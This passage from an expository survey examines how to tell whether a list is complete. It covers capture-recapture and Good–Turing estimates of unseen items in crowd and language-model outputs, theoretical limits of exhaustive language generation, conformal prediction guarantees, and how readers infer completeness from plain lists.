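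The overshoot came from "streakers", workers who submit far more answers than everyone else. A worker seldom gives the same answer twice, so a streaker adds many items that nobody else has named yet. If a single worker gave all the answers, every item would appear once and the estimated total would be infinite. Trushkowsky and colleagues therefore limited how many once-only items they counted from each worker. The limit was the average among the ten workers with the most once-only items, and the correction never removed more than 40% of a worker's once-only items. This greatly reduced the overshoot in two runs with pronounced streakers. In a simulation, the problem mostly disappeared once more than nine or ten workers shared the task equally. One long list from a model has the same defect as one streaker's answers, so the method needs many separate lists.

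The ice-cream estimate never stabilised. Its γ was 5.84, compared with 0.53 for the states, and new flavours kept appearing. For sets like this, Trushkowsky and colleagues suggest predicting only how many new items a little more effort would bring. This worked very well for the states, where after 150 answers they predicted 3.4 new names from the next 100 and got 3.5. It was less reliable for ice cream, where after 1,000 answers they predicted 35 new flavours from the next 200 and got 55.

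Luggen, Difallah and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Parametric Class Completeness Estimators for Collaborative Knowledge Graphs*, applied the same formulas to Wikidata without paid workers. They treated each 30-day period of its edit history as one sample, which includes every item mentioned in at least one edit during that period. They compared the estimates for eight classes with counts from outside sources. The last column below is calculated from the average gap they report between the simple Good–Turing estimate and the number of items recorded by the end of the last period.

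| Class | Outside count | Recorded in Wikidata | Good–Turing estimate (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Municipalities of the Czech Republic | 6,258 | 6,256 | 6,257 |
| Paintings by Vincent van Gogh | 864 | 848 | 850 |
| Skyscrapers | 4,669 | 4,222 | 4,700 |
| Hospitals | 12,090 | 10,215 | 11,000 |
| Volcanoes | 1,500 | 1,273 | 1,370 |
| Video game consoles | 184 | 144 | 150 |
| Cathedrals in Mexico | 93 | 63 | 64 |
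| Mountains | 1,000,809 | 444,222 | 589,000 |

For five of the eight classes, the estimate converged to within about 10% of the outside count. But Wikidata already held at least 84% of the items in those five, so the estimate had little left to add. It did worst on the classes with the largest gaps. (Some of the outside counts are rough too. Luggen and colleagues have doubts about the one for mountains, and the one for volcanoes comes from a page about active volcanoes.)

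The cathedrals are the most worrying case because almost a third were missing, yet the estimate was only one higher than the number on record. An edit can only mention a cathedral that someone has already entered, so if editors keep returning to the same 63 entries, the formula indicates that the list is nearly complete.

Large imports cause the opposite error, an overestimate. When someone adds hundreds of entries at once, many appear only once in the edit history, and the estimate jumps. Chao92 was especially sensitive to this, and its final estimate for consoles was about 290, when the true count was 184. Luggen and colleagues got the smallest errors overall with the jackknife and with a Good–Turing estimate that caps the number of items seen once. They adapted the cap from a 2013 version of the crowd study, in which Trushkowsky and colleagues limited each worker's once-only items to two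 standard deviations above the mean of the other workers.

### How many theorems a model knows

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) made the most extensive use of these methods on language models in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*. They built a system called KnowSum to estimate how much models know beyond what they happen to say. They preferred this to asking a model how many theorems it knows, because models often give inconsistent or exaggerated answers.

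They asked nine models, all since superseded, for lists of 20 mathematical theorems, and planned to collect 30,000 lists from each model. In the theorem prompt, they requested variety and rare examples. They also asked for 3,000 lists of 50 human diseases. A program then looked up each theorem on Wikipedia and two mathematical reference sites, discarded any it could not find, and merged names that led to the same page. Diseases had to match an entry in the Human Disease Ontology, a catalogue of 11,872 diseases.

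To estimate a model's total knowledge, Li and colleagues predicted how many new items would appear in a much larger sample. Let *t* be the size of the further sample relative to the first one, and let *f*ₛ be the number of items seen exactly *s* times. The classical prediction is

*t* × *f*₁ − *t*² × *f*₂ + *t*³ × *f*₃ − …

For the lighthouse novels, ten more lists (*t* = 1) should bring 6 − 3 + 2 − 3 = 2 new novels. The last two terms come from the two novels on nine lists and the three on all ten. For twenty more lists (*t* = 2), those terms grow to 1,024 and −3,072, and the formula predicts −2,048 new novels. *UCS* (2026), which uses the formula to choose examples for prompts, also reports that the formula's alternating terms make it very unstable when *t* is large.

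The smoothed Good–Turing estimator fixes this by ignoring items seen more than *k* times and shrinking the remaining terms. It multiplies the term for *f*ₛ by the probability of at least *s* successes in *k* independent trials, each with success probability 1/(*t* + 1). With *k* = 6, it predicts 3.2 new novels in twenty more lists, which is at least possible. Li and colleagues chose *k* from 6, 8 and 10 by testing which value best predicted held-out data.

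They then set *t* to 100 and divided the number of items seen by the estimated total, to get what they call the seen knowledge ratio:

seen knowledge ratio = seen / (seen + estimated unseen)

The table gives their results for items with "theorem" in the name and for all human diseases.

| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Ratio | Diseases seen | Estimated total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
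| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 0.59 | 589 | 1,096 | 0.54 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 0.82 | 523 | 706 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 0.84 | 1,777 | 7,564 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 0.78 | 1,374 | 3,002 | 0.46 |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 0.63 | 859 | 1,276 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 0.38 | 763 | 763 | 1.00 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 0.60 | 213 | 686 | 0.31 |
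| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 0.61 | 193 | 752 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 0.19 | 298 | 306 | 0.97 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models typically express only 20–50% of what they know, although seven of the nine ratios for theorems are above that range. They also note that the estimates change the ranking of models. GPT-3.5 Turbo named more theorems than GPT-4o but has a lower estimated total, because more of GPT-4o's theorems were rare. Under a broader definition that includes items such as lemmas, laws and formulas, GPT-4o's estimated lead grows, with a total of 2,410 against 1,703 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

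The estimator was tested by hiding half, two-thirds or three-quarters of the lists and predicting how many theorems appeared only in the hidden part. The predictions were close to the true numbers. But these tests correspond to *t* = 1, 2 and 3, and nobody has tested the estimates at *t* = 100, the value used for the totals in the table. For a model with 30,000 lists, *t* = 100 means three million more lists.

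Li and colleagues chose 100 because the estimates level off at around *t* = 80. But the formula makes every estimate level off, however many theorems the model can produce, so the plateau is not evidence that the model has run out. As *t* grows, the weight on items seen once approaches *k*, the weight on items seen twice approaches −*k*(*k* − 1)/2, and the other weights also approach fixed values.

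The choice of *k* can also affect the estimate more than the choice of model does. In another task, the models answered 340 biomedical questions, and Li and colleagues counted the subject keywords of the documents behind each correct answer. If every keyword had appeared exactly once, the formula would give a ratio of 0.15 for *k* = 6, 0.12 for *k* = 8 and 0.10 for *k* = 10. The reported ratios are 0.15 for both models with *k* = 6, between 0.12 and 0.14 for the six with *k* = 8, and 0.10 for the one with *k* = 10. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash covered nearly the same number of keywords, 2,290 and 2,222, but their estimated totals are 19,744 and 14,898. Nearly all of that difference comes from using *k* = 8 for DeepSeek-V3 and *k* = 6 for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

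In a related task, the models wrote search queries for a medical database, and the ratios were between 0.20 and 0.31. The unseen keywords in these two tasks belong to questions that nobody asked, so they are weak evidence about whether any one answer was complete. The last two tasks were to name a possible use of language models and a job that a model might dream of having, each repeated 1,000 times. The ratio was between 0.21 and 0.24 in both tasks for seven of the nine models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.23 and 0.24).

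The totals also probably do not measure knowledge. By these estimates, Llama 3 3B, a very small model, knows more than six times as many theorems as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A more likely explanation is that Llama's lists varied more. Part of the gap may also come from the number of lists. Claude's most frequent theorem appears 5,008 times and Gemini's 30,000 times, which suggests that Claude's figures come from only about 5,000 lists. The estimated totals rose when Li and colleagues gave clearer instructions, asked for more items per list or used sampling settings that make the output more random, none of which could have taught a model new theorems.

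### Fabrications, unspoken items and shared sources

An item that came up only once in the crowd studies was usually a real one that few people thought of, but in a model's lists it may well be a fabrication. When a model invents different false items each time, each is especially likely to appear only once, and every such item raises the estimate of how many true ones are missing. If four of the six novels seen once do not exist, removing them leaves ten novels, two seen once and three seen twice, and lowers Chao's estimate from 20 to 10.7.

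McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, used the same signal to detect errors. They took ten answers to each question from five fairly small models and estimated how many different answers each model could give, including those it had not yet given. A high estimate was among the better signs that the model's answer was wrong. Many of their questions had a single right answer, so variety mostly meant error. When a question asks for a list, variety can mean either error or a long list of true answers, and the counts alone are not enough to tell which.

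Fabrications also distort comparisons of two lists. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes that if one list is perfect, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate equals the true total divided by the other list's precision. For example, a perfect list of Brazil's ten neighbours shares seven names with the list of eight that includes Chile, so the estimate is 10 × 8 / 7 ≈ 11.4 neighbours.

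The remedy is to check each item before counting it, as Li and colleagues did. This is practical when people can look up individual items but have no full list. The program must also recognise different names for the same item, because otherwise it counts an unmatched spelling as a separate item seen once.

Checking does not help with true items that the model never produces. A model that has read about only seven of Brazil's neighbours may name the same seven in all ten lists. No name appears in only one list, so the estimated missing mass is zero and the estimated total is seven. The estimates are the same if the model has stored the other three but never recalls them, as in the extreme cases from *Inside-Out*.

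In the disease results, Qwen2.5 7B named 763 diseases and its estimated total is also 763, so its seen knowledge ratio is 1.00. But the catalogue has 11,872 diseases, so the model's recall was only 6.4%, even over 3,000 lists. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies a version of Chao's formula to model outputs, states that such estimates cover what this sampling process has not yet drawn, not everything that another process could find. They are therefore useful for deciding whether to ask the same model again, but a low estimate of missing items is weak evidence that a list is complete. The same limitation applies to the missing mass in proofs about hallucination and in some conformal methods, whenever the samples come from the model and not from the world.

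Using a second model as the second catch may not solve this. It could know items that the first one doesn't, but models learn from much the same text and tend to recall the same famous items. In the theorem study, the Pythagorean theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems were each among the eight most frequent answers for seven of the nine models.

Suppose a set has 40 items, ten of them famous. Two models each list the ten famous items and five of the other 30, only one of which appears on both lists. Each list has 15 items and they share 11, so the estimate is 15 × 15 / 11 ≈ 20, half the true number. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, found that dependence between incomplete logs of an AI agent's actions can also make such estimates wrong without any sign of it in the output. Two models that largely agree may therefore have nearly complete lists,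 or they may have learned the same well-known part of a much longer one. A source compiled in a different way, such as a library's subject catalogue for the lighthouse novels, would make a better second sample, although it too probably covers famous books best.

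## Theorems on listing everything without error, and statistical guarantees

The overlap between a model's lists is no evidence about items that the model never produces. Another method might do better, but computer scientists have proved that, for many collections of sets, no program that learns only from examples can eventually name every member of a set without also naming items that don't belong to it. Other researchers have developed statistical guarantees, which allow mistakes but limit how often they happen. Most apply to giving one correct answer rather than a complete list.

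### A game with a hidden set

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game between a generator and an adversary. The game uses sets called "languages", whose members can be anything, including whole numbers.

1. Both players know a list of candidate sets. The list may go on forever, and each set has infinitely many members. The adversary secretly picks one of them as the true set.
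2. At each step, the adversary reveals a member of the true set. It can choose the order, but it has to reveal every member eventually.
3. The generator then names an item that the adversary has not revealed. It never learns whether that item belongs to the true set.
4. The generator wins if there is some step after which everything it names belongs to the true set.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a generator can win this game for every such list of candidates. This was surprising because Gold and Angluin had shown decades earlier that a learner often cannot work out which candidate is the true set, however many examples it sees.

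*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarises the winning method. At each step, the generator builds a chain of candidate sets, each containing everything revealed so far and lying inside the one before. It then names a new item from a set far down the chain. After enough steps, the true set is in the chain and every later set lies inside it, so the new item belongs to the true set.

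The generator has not identified the true set in the chain, so it has to keep moving to smaller sets. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that it may draw from an ever thinner part of the true set, and they ask whether this loss is necessary.

A learner can also settle on the right answer without ever knowing that it is right. In another of their examples, a learner must decide whether the true set is all strings or only those of even length. It can answer "even" until an odd-length string appears and then switch, which always leads to the right answer. But if the true set is the even-length strings, the learner can never rule out that an odd-length string is still to come.

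### Why covering the whole set can be impossible

Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, proved that the loss is unavoidable for some collections. Exhaustive generation depends on what the generator would output if the adversary stopped and the generator carried on alone forever. If the adversary stops at any step from some point on, this output must contain only finitely many false items and, together with everything already revealed or named, cover the whole true set.

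In their counterexample, one candidate is the set of all whole numbers, including negative ones. Each of the others starts at some whole number and contains everything above it, such as "0 and up" or "−3 and up".

A generator can easily avoid errors here, whichever candidate is true, by always naming the number after the largest one revealed. But then it never names anything lower than the numbers it has seen.

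Now suppose a generator aims for full coverage, and the adversary reveals 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The true set could be "0 and up", so at some step the generator's planned continuation must contain only finitely many negative numbers. The adversary then reveals −1 and counts up from 0 again, going further than before. The true set could now be "−1 and up", so at some later step the planned continuation must contain only finitely many numbers below −1. The adversary then reveals −2, and so on without end.

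Over the whole game, the adversary reveals every whole number, so the true set is all whole numbers. But again and again, the generator's plan contained only finitely many numbers below some point. Only finitely many numbers had been revealed or named by then, so infinitely many negative numbers were missing. The generator therefore never reaches a step after which it always covers the set. It could have planned to name all whole numbers from the start, but then it would have named infinitely many false ones if the true set had been "0 and up".

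Finite evidence may not rule out a smaller set. For example, any finite selection of whole numbers has a lowest member, and the set of all whole numbers from that member up also contains the entire selection. Angluin showed that a learner can identify the true set only if every candidate set has a "tell-tale", a finite group of its members that no smaller candidate within it fully contains. Charikar and Pabbaraju proved that a weaker version of this condition determines whether exhaustive generation is possible.

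In some cases, a generator can cover a set that no learner can identify. Suppose the candidates are the set of all integers and every set that lacks exactly one integer. A generator that lists 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on covers any of these sets and makes at most one mistake. But it can never determine whether one of its items was false, because the adversary might still reveal any number the adversary has not yet shown.

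Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, replaced the adversary with random samples from the true set and proved a more general result. They require a generator's possible outputs to match the true set, excluding the examples it has seen, with probability approaching 1 as examples accumulate. If no learner can identify the true set within a collection of candidates, no generator that writes text piece by piece can meet this requirement. This limit applies to current language models, even when they use tools such as a code interpreter. Without requiring full coverage, the chance of an error falls exponentially with the number of examples.

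The proof is by contradiction. If such a generator existed, a learner could identify the true set by checking which strings the generator can output. Kalavasis and colleagues also considered two weaker requirements. One allows any finite number of omissions, and the other also allows false items, provided the output is closer to the true set than to any other candidate. Both are still impossible to meet for the same collections if the generator must eventually settle on a fixed range of outputs.

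### What the game leaves out

The most obvious difference from real questions is that the sets in these theorems are infinite. Kleinberg and Mullainathan exclude finite sets because a generator would run out of new items to name. If every candidate set were finite, a learner that repeated everything revealed so far would eventually have the whole list, although it could not tell from the examples alone that the list was complete. So the theorems don't show that it is impossible to list all ten of Brazil's neighbours.

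The learner in this game also sees only true examples. Kalavasis and colleagues show that full coverage becomes possible for every countable collection (one whose sets can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on) if the learner sees items labelled as false as well. They take this as a reason to give models human feedback after their initial training. A statement that a list is complete provides similar information, because it implies that anything not on the list does not belong.

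On the other hand, the game doesn't limit how many examples a generator can see before it succeeds. *Language Generation* (2025) finds that when the candidates are a finite family of regular languages, which are sets defined by simple patterns, the number of examples needed grows double-exponentially with the size of the family. If the number were 2 to the power of 2ˢ for size *s*, a family of size 5 would require about 4 billion examples, and one of size 6 about 18 billion billion. A generator that is guaranteed to succeed eventually may therefore need too many examples to be useful in practice.

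Real training text also never mentions some true items. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) studies an adversary that reveals only part of the true set. If the adversary reveals at least a share α (defined below), a generator can still name at least α/3 of the set and eventually stop making errors.

### Partial coverage and its gaps

Much of the research since 2024 has been about how large a share of the true set a generator can cover. To define a share of an infinite set, researchers put its members in order, for example by importance, and calculate what share of the first *n* the generator ever names. They then take the lowest level that this share keeps returning to as *n* grows. According to *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026), the first guarantee of this kind was 1/8.

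The guarantee has since risen to 1/2 for every countable collection. It cannot go higher because an item that the adversary reveals first does not count for the generator. Even if the generator knew the true set, the adversary could reveal about half of it first. If the generator named nine items per step, the limit would be 9/10.

A list with high recall may still have its omissions concentrated in one place. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) gives the example of a set that contains all positive whole numbers except those from 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ + *k*, for every *k*. Only 210 of the first million or so numbers are missing, or 0.02%, and the percentage keeps shrinking. But the gaps grow without limit, and the one that starts at 524,288 is already 20 numbers long. Similarly, a list of novels could have high recall and still lack every novel written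 in Portuguese.

Kleinberg and Wei therefore measure the share within every large stretch of the set, not just stretches that start at the beginning. For some countable collections, every generator that eventually stops making errors must leave arbitrarily large stretches almost empty. A later paper, *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026), calculates the best possible local share for each candidate. When the items lie along a single line, one generator can achieve the best share for all candidates. When they vary in two or more dimensions, such as topic and period, achieving the best share for one candidate can mean a lower share for another.

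Allowing a generator to make more errors does not always let it cover more of the true set. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) lets the generator name false items forever, as long as they make up no more than a given share of its steps. This helps with some uncountable collections for which no generator can stop making errors altogether. But the paper also constructs a collection for which the generator's share of the true set stays at zero no matter how many errors it is allowed.

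### Facts that appear once in training

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) derives a minimum fabrication rate from the training data. In its simplified setting, each document states at most one fact, and every stated fact is true. The facts are arbitrary, like what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, so no rule predicts the ones missing from the data.

Calibration here concerns how often a model generates a statement, not how confident it says it is. A model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear in real text with that same probability on average. The theorem then says that, for at least 99% of training sets,

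fabrication rate ≥ *m* − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible false statements) − 7/√*n*

where *n* is the number of training documents and *m* is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by *n*. This is the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass. The formula assumes that statements absent from the training data are, on average, equally likely to be true.

Suppose there are a million documents and 200,000 of the facts appear only once. Then *m* is 0.20, and about 20% of the facts in new documents will be missing from the training data. A calibrated model must give unseen statements a total probability of about 20%. But it can't distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly everything it generates from this group is false. With a billion possible false statements for each fact, the bound for a perfectly calibrated model is 0.20 − 0.007, or about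 19%.

Kalai and Vempala stress that fabrication is not inevitable, despite their paper's title. Further training can reduce it, but makes the model less calibrated. They also see no statistical reason for models to invent references to books and articles, because most real publications are mentioned many times.

The theorem sets no minimum on omission. A model that repeated only facts from its training data would fabricate nothing, but it would be badly calibrated in this sense and would omit every fact absent from that data. In the example, those absent facts account for about 20% of mentions in new documents but, as with the lighthouse novels, the missing mass does not determine how many there are.

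### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction allows for a model's errors and lets a developer choose how often they occur. Suppose a developer has a calibration set of 19 questions, each with one known answer, from the same source as the questions users will ask. The model assigns a confidence to each candidate answer, and the developer wants sets of answers that contain the right one at least 90% of the time.

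1. **Scores:** for each calibration question, the developer subtracts the model's confidence in the right answer from 1. A high score means that the model considered the right answer unlikely.
2. **Quantile:** the developer sorts the *N* scores from low to high and picks the one in position (*N* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the accepted error rate. Here that is 20 × 0.9 = 18. Suppose the 18th score is 0.85.
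3. **Prediction set:** for a new question, the set includes every answer with a score of at most 0.85, meaning a confidence of at least 0.15.

If a user asks for the capital of Suriname and the model gives 0.70 to Paramaribo, 0.20 to Georgetown and 0.06 to Cayenne, the set contains Paramaribo and Georgetown.

The new question comes from the same source as the other 19, so the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest 18 is 18/20, or 90%, and in that case the right answer is in the set. This guarantee holds even if the model's confidences are inaccurate, although poor ones make the sets larger. But it requires enough calibration questions. With only eight, the cutoff would be the ninth-lowest score, which doesn't exist, so the set would have to contain every possible answer.

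The same steps can guarantee a complete list if the candidates form a closed pool. For the council of 40 members, a developer could take 19 past votes with a published record and score each vote as 1 minus the lowest confidence that the model gave to anyone who voted against. For a new vote, the list would contain every member for whom 1 minus the model's confidence is no higher than the 18th lowest of these scores. It would include all the opponents at least 90% of the time, probably along with some members who voted in favour.

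This depends on the model scoring all 40 members. A novel that the model fails to generate gets no score, so the developer has to treat its score as infinite. If the model misses a correct novel in just two of the 19 calibration questions, the 18th score is infinite, and the only list that meets the guarantee is one of every novel ever written.

### What the published methods promise

Nobody can check every possible answer to an open-ended question, so researchers work with a limited number of sampled answers. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example, Quach and colleagues' conformal language modelling. This method calibrates rules for when to stop sampling and aims for a set with at least one correct answer. If the model produces a correct answer within the allowed number of samples for only 70% of questions, a 90% guarantee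 is impossible.

Noorani and colleagues get around this with a label, "Everything Else", for all the answers the model has not produced. They guarantee that the set either contains the true answer or carries the label. The method estimates the missing mass, which here is the probability that the true answer is not among the samples. It keeps sampling as long as each new answer reduces that probability enough, then uses the estimate to help decide whether to add the label. The guarantee holds even if these estimates are poor, because the developer calibrates the final step on questions with known answers.

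The label is the closest these methods come to a warning that something may be missing. But it refers to one true answer per question, so a set without the label could contain that answer and lack nine other correct ones.

In *MiRD*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) split the risk into two parts. The model may fail to produce any acceptable answer, or it may produce one that a later filter removes. To bound the first risk, they take the number of calibration questions on which sampling failed, add one, and divide by the total number of calibration questions plus one. With 49 failures in 999 questions, this gives 5%. If they set the filter's error rate at 10%, the total risk is at most 15% on average. The bound on the second risk requires the extra assumption that the scores of acceptable sampled answers behave like the scores of the known answers in the calibration set.

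In one experiment, a small open model answered trivia questions. With a strict test of whether an answer matched the reference, sampling failed on 13.5% of questions with five samples and 7.6% with twenty. With a lenient test, it failed on 1.1% and 0.4%. The filter keeps answers that recur across samples. This makes sense when a question has one right answer, but when it has many, the filter would tend to remove true items that the model rarely gives.

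No-miss coverage is the only one of these guarantees that concerns all true claims. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces it. The method represents a model's reasoning as a graph in which each claim depends on earlier ones. For each calibration question, it finds the smallest part of the graph that contains all the true claims and calculates that part's score. It then uses these scores to set a threshold so that, for a new question, the part it keeps includes every true claim with probability at least 1 − α.

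However, Wang and colleagues define the true claims as the correct ones in the graph the model generates. A true claim that the model never made therefore does not count as missed, and deleting nothing would give perfect no-miss coverage. With a 90% target, the method came close to deleting nothing. It kept 90–96% of the claims on three sets of questions, including about one false claim for every two questions. When they instead required that no false claim remain, it kept only 25–35%.

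The table applies each promise to a list of Brazil's neighbours.

| Method | What it promises, at the chosen rate | A very incomplete list that would count as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal language modelling | At least one correct answer | Argentina |
| Missing-mass conformal prediction | The reference answer, or the "Everything Else" label | Argentina, if that is the reference answer |
| MiRD | At least one correct answer | Argentina |
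| No-miss coverage | Every true claim that the model generated | The seven correct names, if the model generated only those |

### One correct answer and all of them

The gap between "one" and "all" is large even for a good model. Suppose that each of Brazil's ten neighbours has a 95% chance of being on the list, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is there differs from 1 by about one in ten trillion. The chance that all ten are there is

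0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

As with the council votes, this figure assumes independence. Without that assumption, each neighbour would need a 99% chance of being on the list to ensure a 90% chance that the list is complete.

A guarantee about one answer can still be useful for lists if the developer has full answer keys. For each calibration question, the developer could pick one true item at random and treat it as the right answer. The chance that a list includes a random true item equals the list's recall, so a guarantee of including this item at least 90% of the time would also guarantee an average recall of at least 0.90. The guarantee would be weaker with Noorani and colleagues' method, because a set with the "Everything Else" label would count as having a recall of 1.

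### What an average says about one list

All these guarantees apply to an average over many questions. Suppose 90 of every 100 questions are about well-documented sets, for which a model's lists are always complete, and the other ten are about obscure sets, for which its lists are never complete. A guarantee that 90% of lists are complete would be correct, but a user who asked about an obscure set would always get an incomplete list with that same guarantee. The developer could calibrate separately for each kind of question, but would then need enough examples of each kind.

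The average is also over possible calibration sets. With 19 calibration questions and a 90% target, about one calibration set in twelve produces a threshold whose true success rate is below 80%. With 999 questions, the true rate is usually within a percentage point or two of the target. Hu and colleagues, whose own guarantee holds only on average, point out that conformal language modelling adds a second parameter to limit the chance of an unlucky calibration set.

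More calibration questions do not help if they differ from the ones users ask. To calibrate a guarantee of completeness, a developer needs questions with full answer keys. Such keys exist for council votes and members of the United Nations, but not for novels that feature a lighthouse keeper. A question without a full answer key can't be in the calibration set, so the guarantee does not cover it.

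## How people read lists and notice what is missing

Most lists come with no indication of how complete they are, but readers infer it anyway. If someone asks which countries border Brazil and hears "Argentina, Bolivia and Peru", they will probably conclude that Colombia does not, because it wasn't mentioned.

### Why a plain list implies that there is nothing to add

The philosopher Paul Grice explained inferences of this kind in 1975 by assuming that people cooperate in conversation. Under his maxim of quantity, speakers give as much information as the exchange requires. The listener can therefore reason as follows:

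1. The speaker named three countries.
2. Naming more would have been more informative and just as relevant.
3. The speaker therefore did not know of any more.
4. The speaker knows South America well, so there are no more.

Grice called such a conclusion an implicature, meaning something an utterance conveys without stating it. The fourth step fails if the speaker knows less than the listener assumes. With a language model, the third step is also doubtful, because the model may fail to retrieve a name it has stored.

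In the 1980s, Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof built this expectation into the meaning of questions. On their theory, a question divides the ways the world could be into groups, one for each possible complete answer. Take the question of which of the other twelve countries and territories on the South American mainland border Brazil. Each either does or does not, so there are 2^12 = 4,096 possible complete answers. Suppose someone lists seven correct neighbours. Taken literally, the list leaves the other five open, so 2^5 = 32 answers are still possible. The exhaustive reading, which adds "and no others", leaves only one answer, and it is wrong because it excludes French Guiana, Guyana and Suriname.

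Some questions need only a partial answer. A tourist who asks "Where can I buy a newspaper?" needs one shop, and a local who mentions the kiosk on the corner does not imply that it is the only place in town. Linguists call this the mention-some reading of a question. The wording of a question doesn't always show whether the person wants a complete answer. Someone who asks which novels have a lighthouse keeper may want a book for the weekend or may be compiling a bibliography. A list of a dozen titles would be enough for choosing a book, but it could mislead someone compiling a bibliography if it is incomplete.

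Small words also affect whether readers take a list to be complete. "Brazil's neighbours include Argentina and Peru" removes the suggestion that there are no others, and "Brazil has at least seven neighbours" also leaves room for more. "Brazil borders only Argentina and Peru" literally states that there are no others. A speaker can add "and eight more" to the plain list "Brazil borders Argentina and Peru" without contradiction, but not to the version with "only". An incomplete plain list can therefore mislead even though every word of it is true. "Include" avoids that problem but is not very informative, since it would be equally correct however many names were missing.

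Whether readers take a list to be complete depends as much on context as on wording. *Coverage of Information Extraction from Sentences and Paragraphs* (Razniewski, Jain and colleagues, 2019) compares a biographical sentence that names Barack Obama's children with one about Angelina Jolie bringing children to school. It argues that most people would take only the first list to be complete, because Jolie could have other children who are too young or too old for school. The later survey by Razniewski and colleagues uses a sentence very similar to the Jolie one, "Marie Curie brought her daughters Irène and Eve to school", but concludes that people would assume Curie had no other children, because otherwise the speaker would have said that she brought "only her daughters". Researchers in the same field read these similar sentences differently, so ordinary readers probably do too.

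### Signs of completeness in a text

In the 2019 paper, Razniewski and colleagues also tested whether a program could infer from a text's phrasing that the text names every item. They chose five relations from Wikidata, such as a person's children or a band's members. For each relation, they took well-known subjects with at least two recorded values and assumed that Wikidata's list of values for each subject was complete. They then collected sentences and paragraphs from the subjects' Wikipedia pages that named at least one value, and labelled a text complete if it named them all. Before training, they replaced names and specific numbers with placeholders so the programs had to learn from the wording.

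Of 2,185 sentences that named at least one of a person's children, 6% named all of that person's children. Among paragraphs that named at least one, 12% named them all. Most of the sentences were not meant to list anyone's children, but a reader who treated each as a full list would nearly always be wrong.

The researchers trained two kinds of classifier. One used single words and pairs of neighbouring words, and the other was a small neural network that read the text in sequence. For each relation, the table gives the higher of their two F1 scores and the result of choosing the paragraphs with the most names. F1 here measures how well a method judges whether a whole text is complete.

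| Relation | Most names, paragraphs | Best classifier, paragraphs | Best classifier, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spouses | 40% | 73% | 47% |
| Places of education | 29% | 63% | 64% |
| Band members | 31% | 56% | 60% |
| Children | 19% | 55% | 46% |
| Employers | 20% | 47% | 14% |

The later survey summarises these results as an F1 of 45–75%, which fits the paragraph column. Individual classifiers scored as low as 9% on paragraphs and 0% on sentences, both for employers, and a single sentence rarely covers a person's whole career.

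Wording evidently carries some information about completeness, since the best classifiers did better than counting names for every relation. But only half of the paragraphs that the word-based classifier marked as complete for children were complete, compared with 74% for spouses. Some of these apparent errors may come from the labels, because Wikidata has gaps even for famous people.

The phrases most useful for recognizing a complete list often introduced the list or gave a total, such as "married twice" or "daughters" followed by a name. Others, such as "later married" and "briefly attended", suggest that the paragraph goes through someone's life in order. Words such as "surviving" and "in addition" suggested that the list was incomplete. For example, "Had 5 children, but only Mary and Bob were surviving to adulthood" names only two of the five children.

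A text's length is not a reliable substitute for such clues. In *Predicting Document Coverage for Relation Extraction*, Singhania, Razniewski and Weikum collected 31,366 documents about 520 subjects and tried to predict which ones contained many of the facts about their subject. A document's length, how often it mentioned the subject and the popularity of its website each predicted this only moderately well.

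The clues may also be weaker in text that a language model writes. When a biographer writes "the band consists of" and gives four names, the phrase suggests that the biographer checked the line-up. A model can produce the same phrase because it is common in articles about bands, whether or not the model can recall every member.

### Cars that will not start

In 1978, the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published the best-known experiment on whether people notice gaps in a list. It used a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes. Engineers use fault trees to estimate risks with which they have little direct experience, such as nuclear accidents. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) also describes the experiment.

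Three groups of college students saw different versions of a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full tree had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh category, "all other problems". One group saw the full tree, the second saw it without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and the third saw it without the battery, fuel and engine branches. The students then estimated how many out of every 100 failures to start belonged to each category they could see.

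Students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems" and 39% under starting, ignition and mischief. Students who did not see those three branches should therefore have put 46.8% under "other", but they put only about double the 7.8% there. They moved most of the 39% to the three remaining branches.

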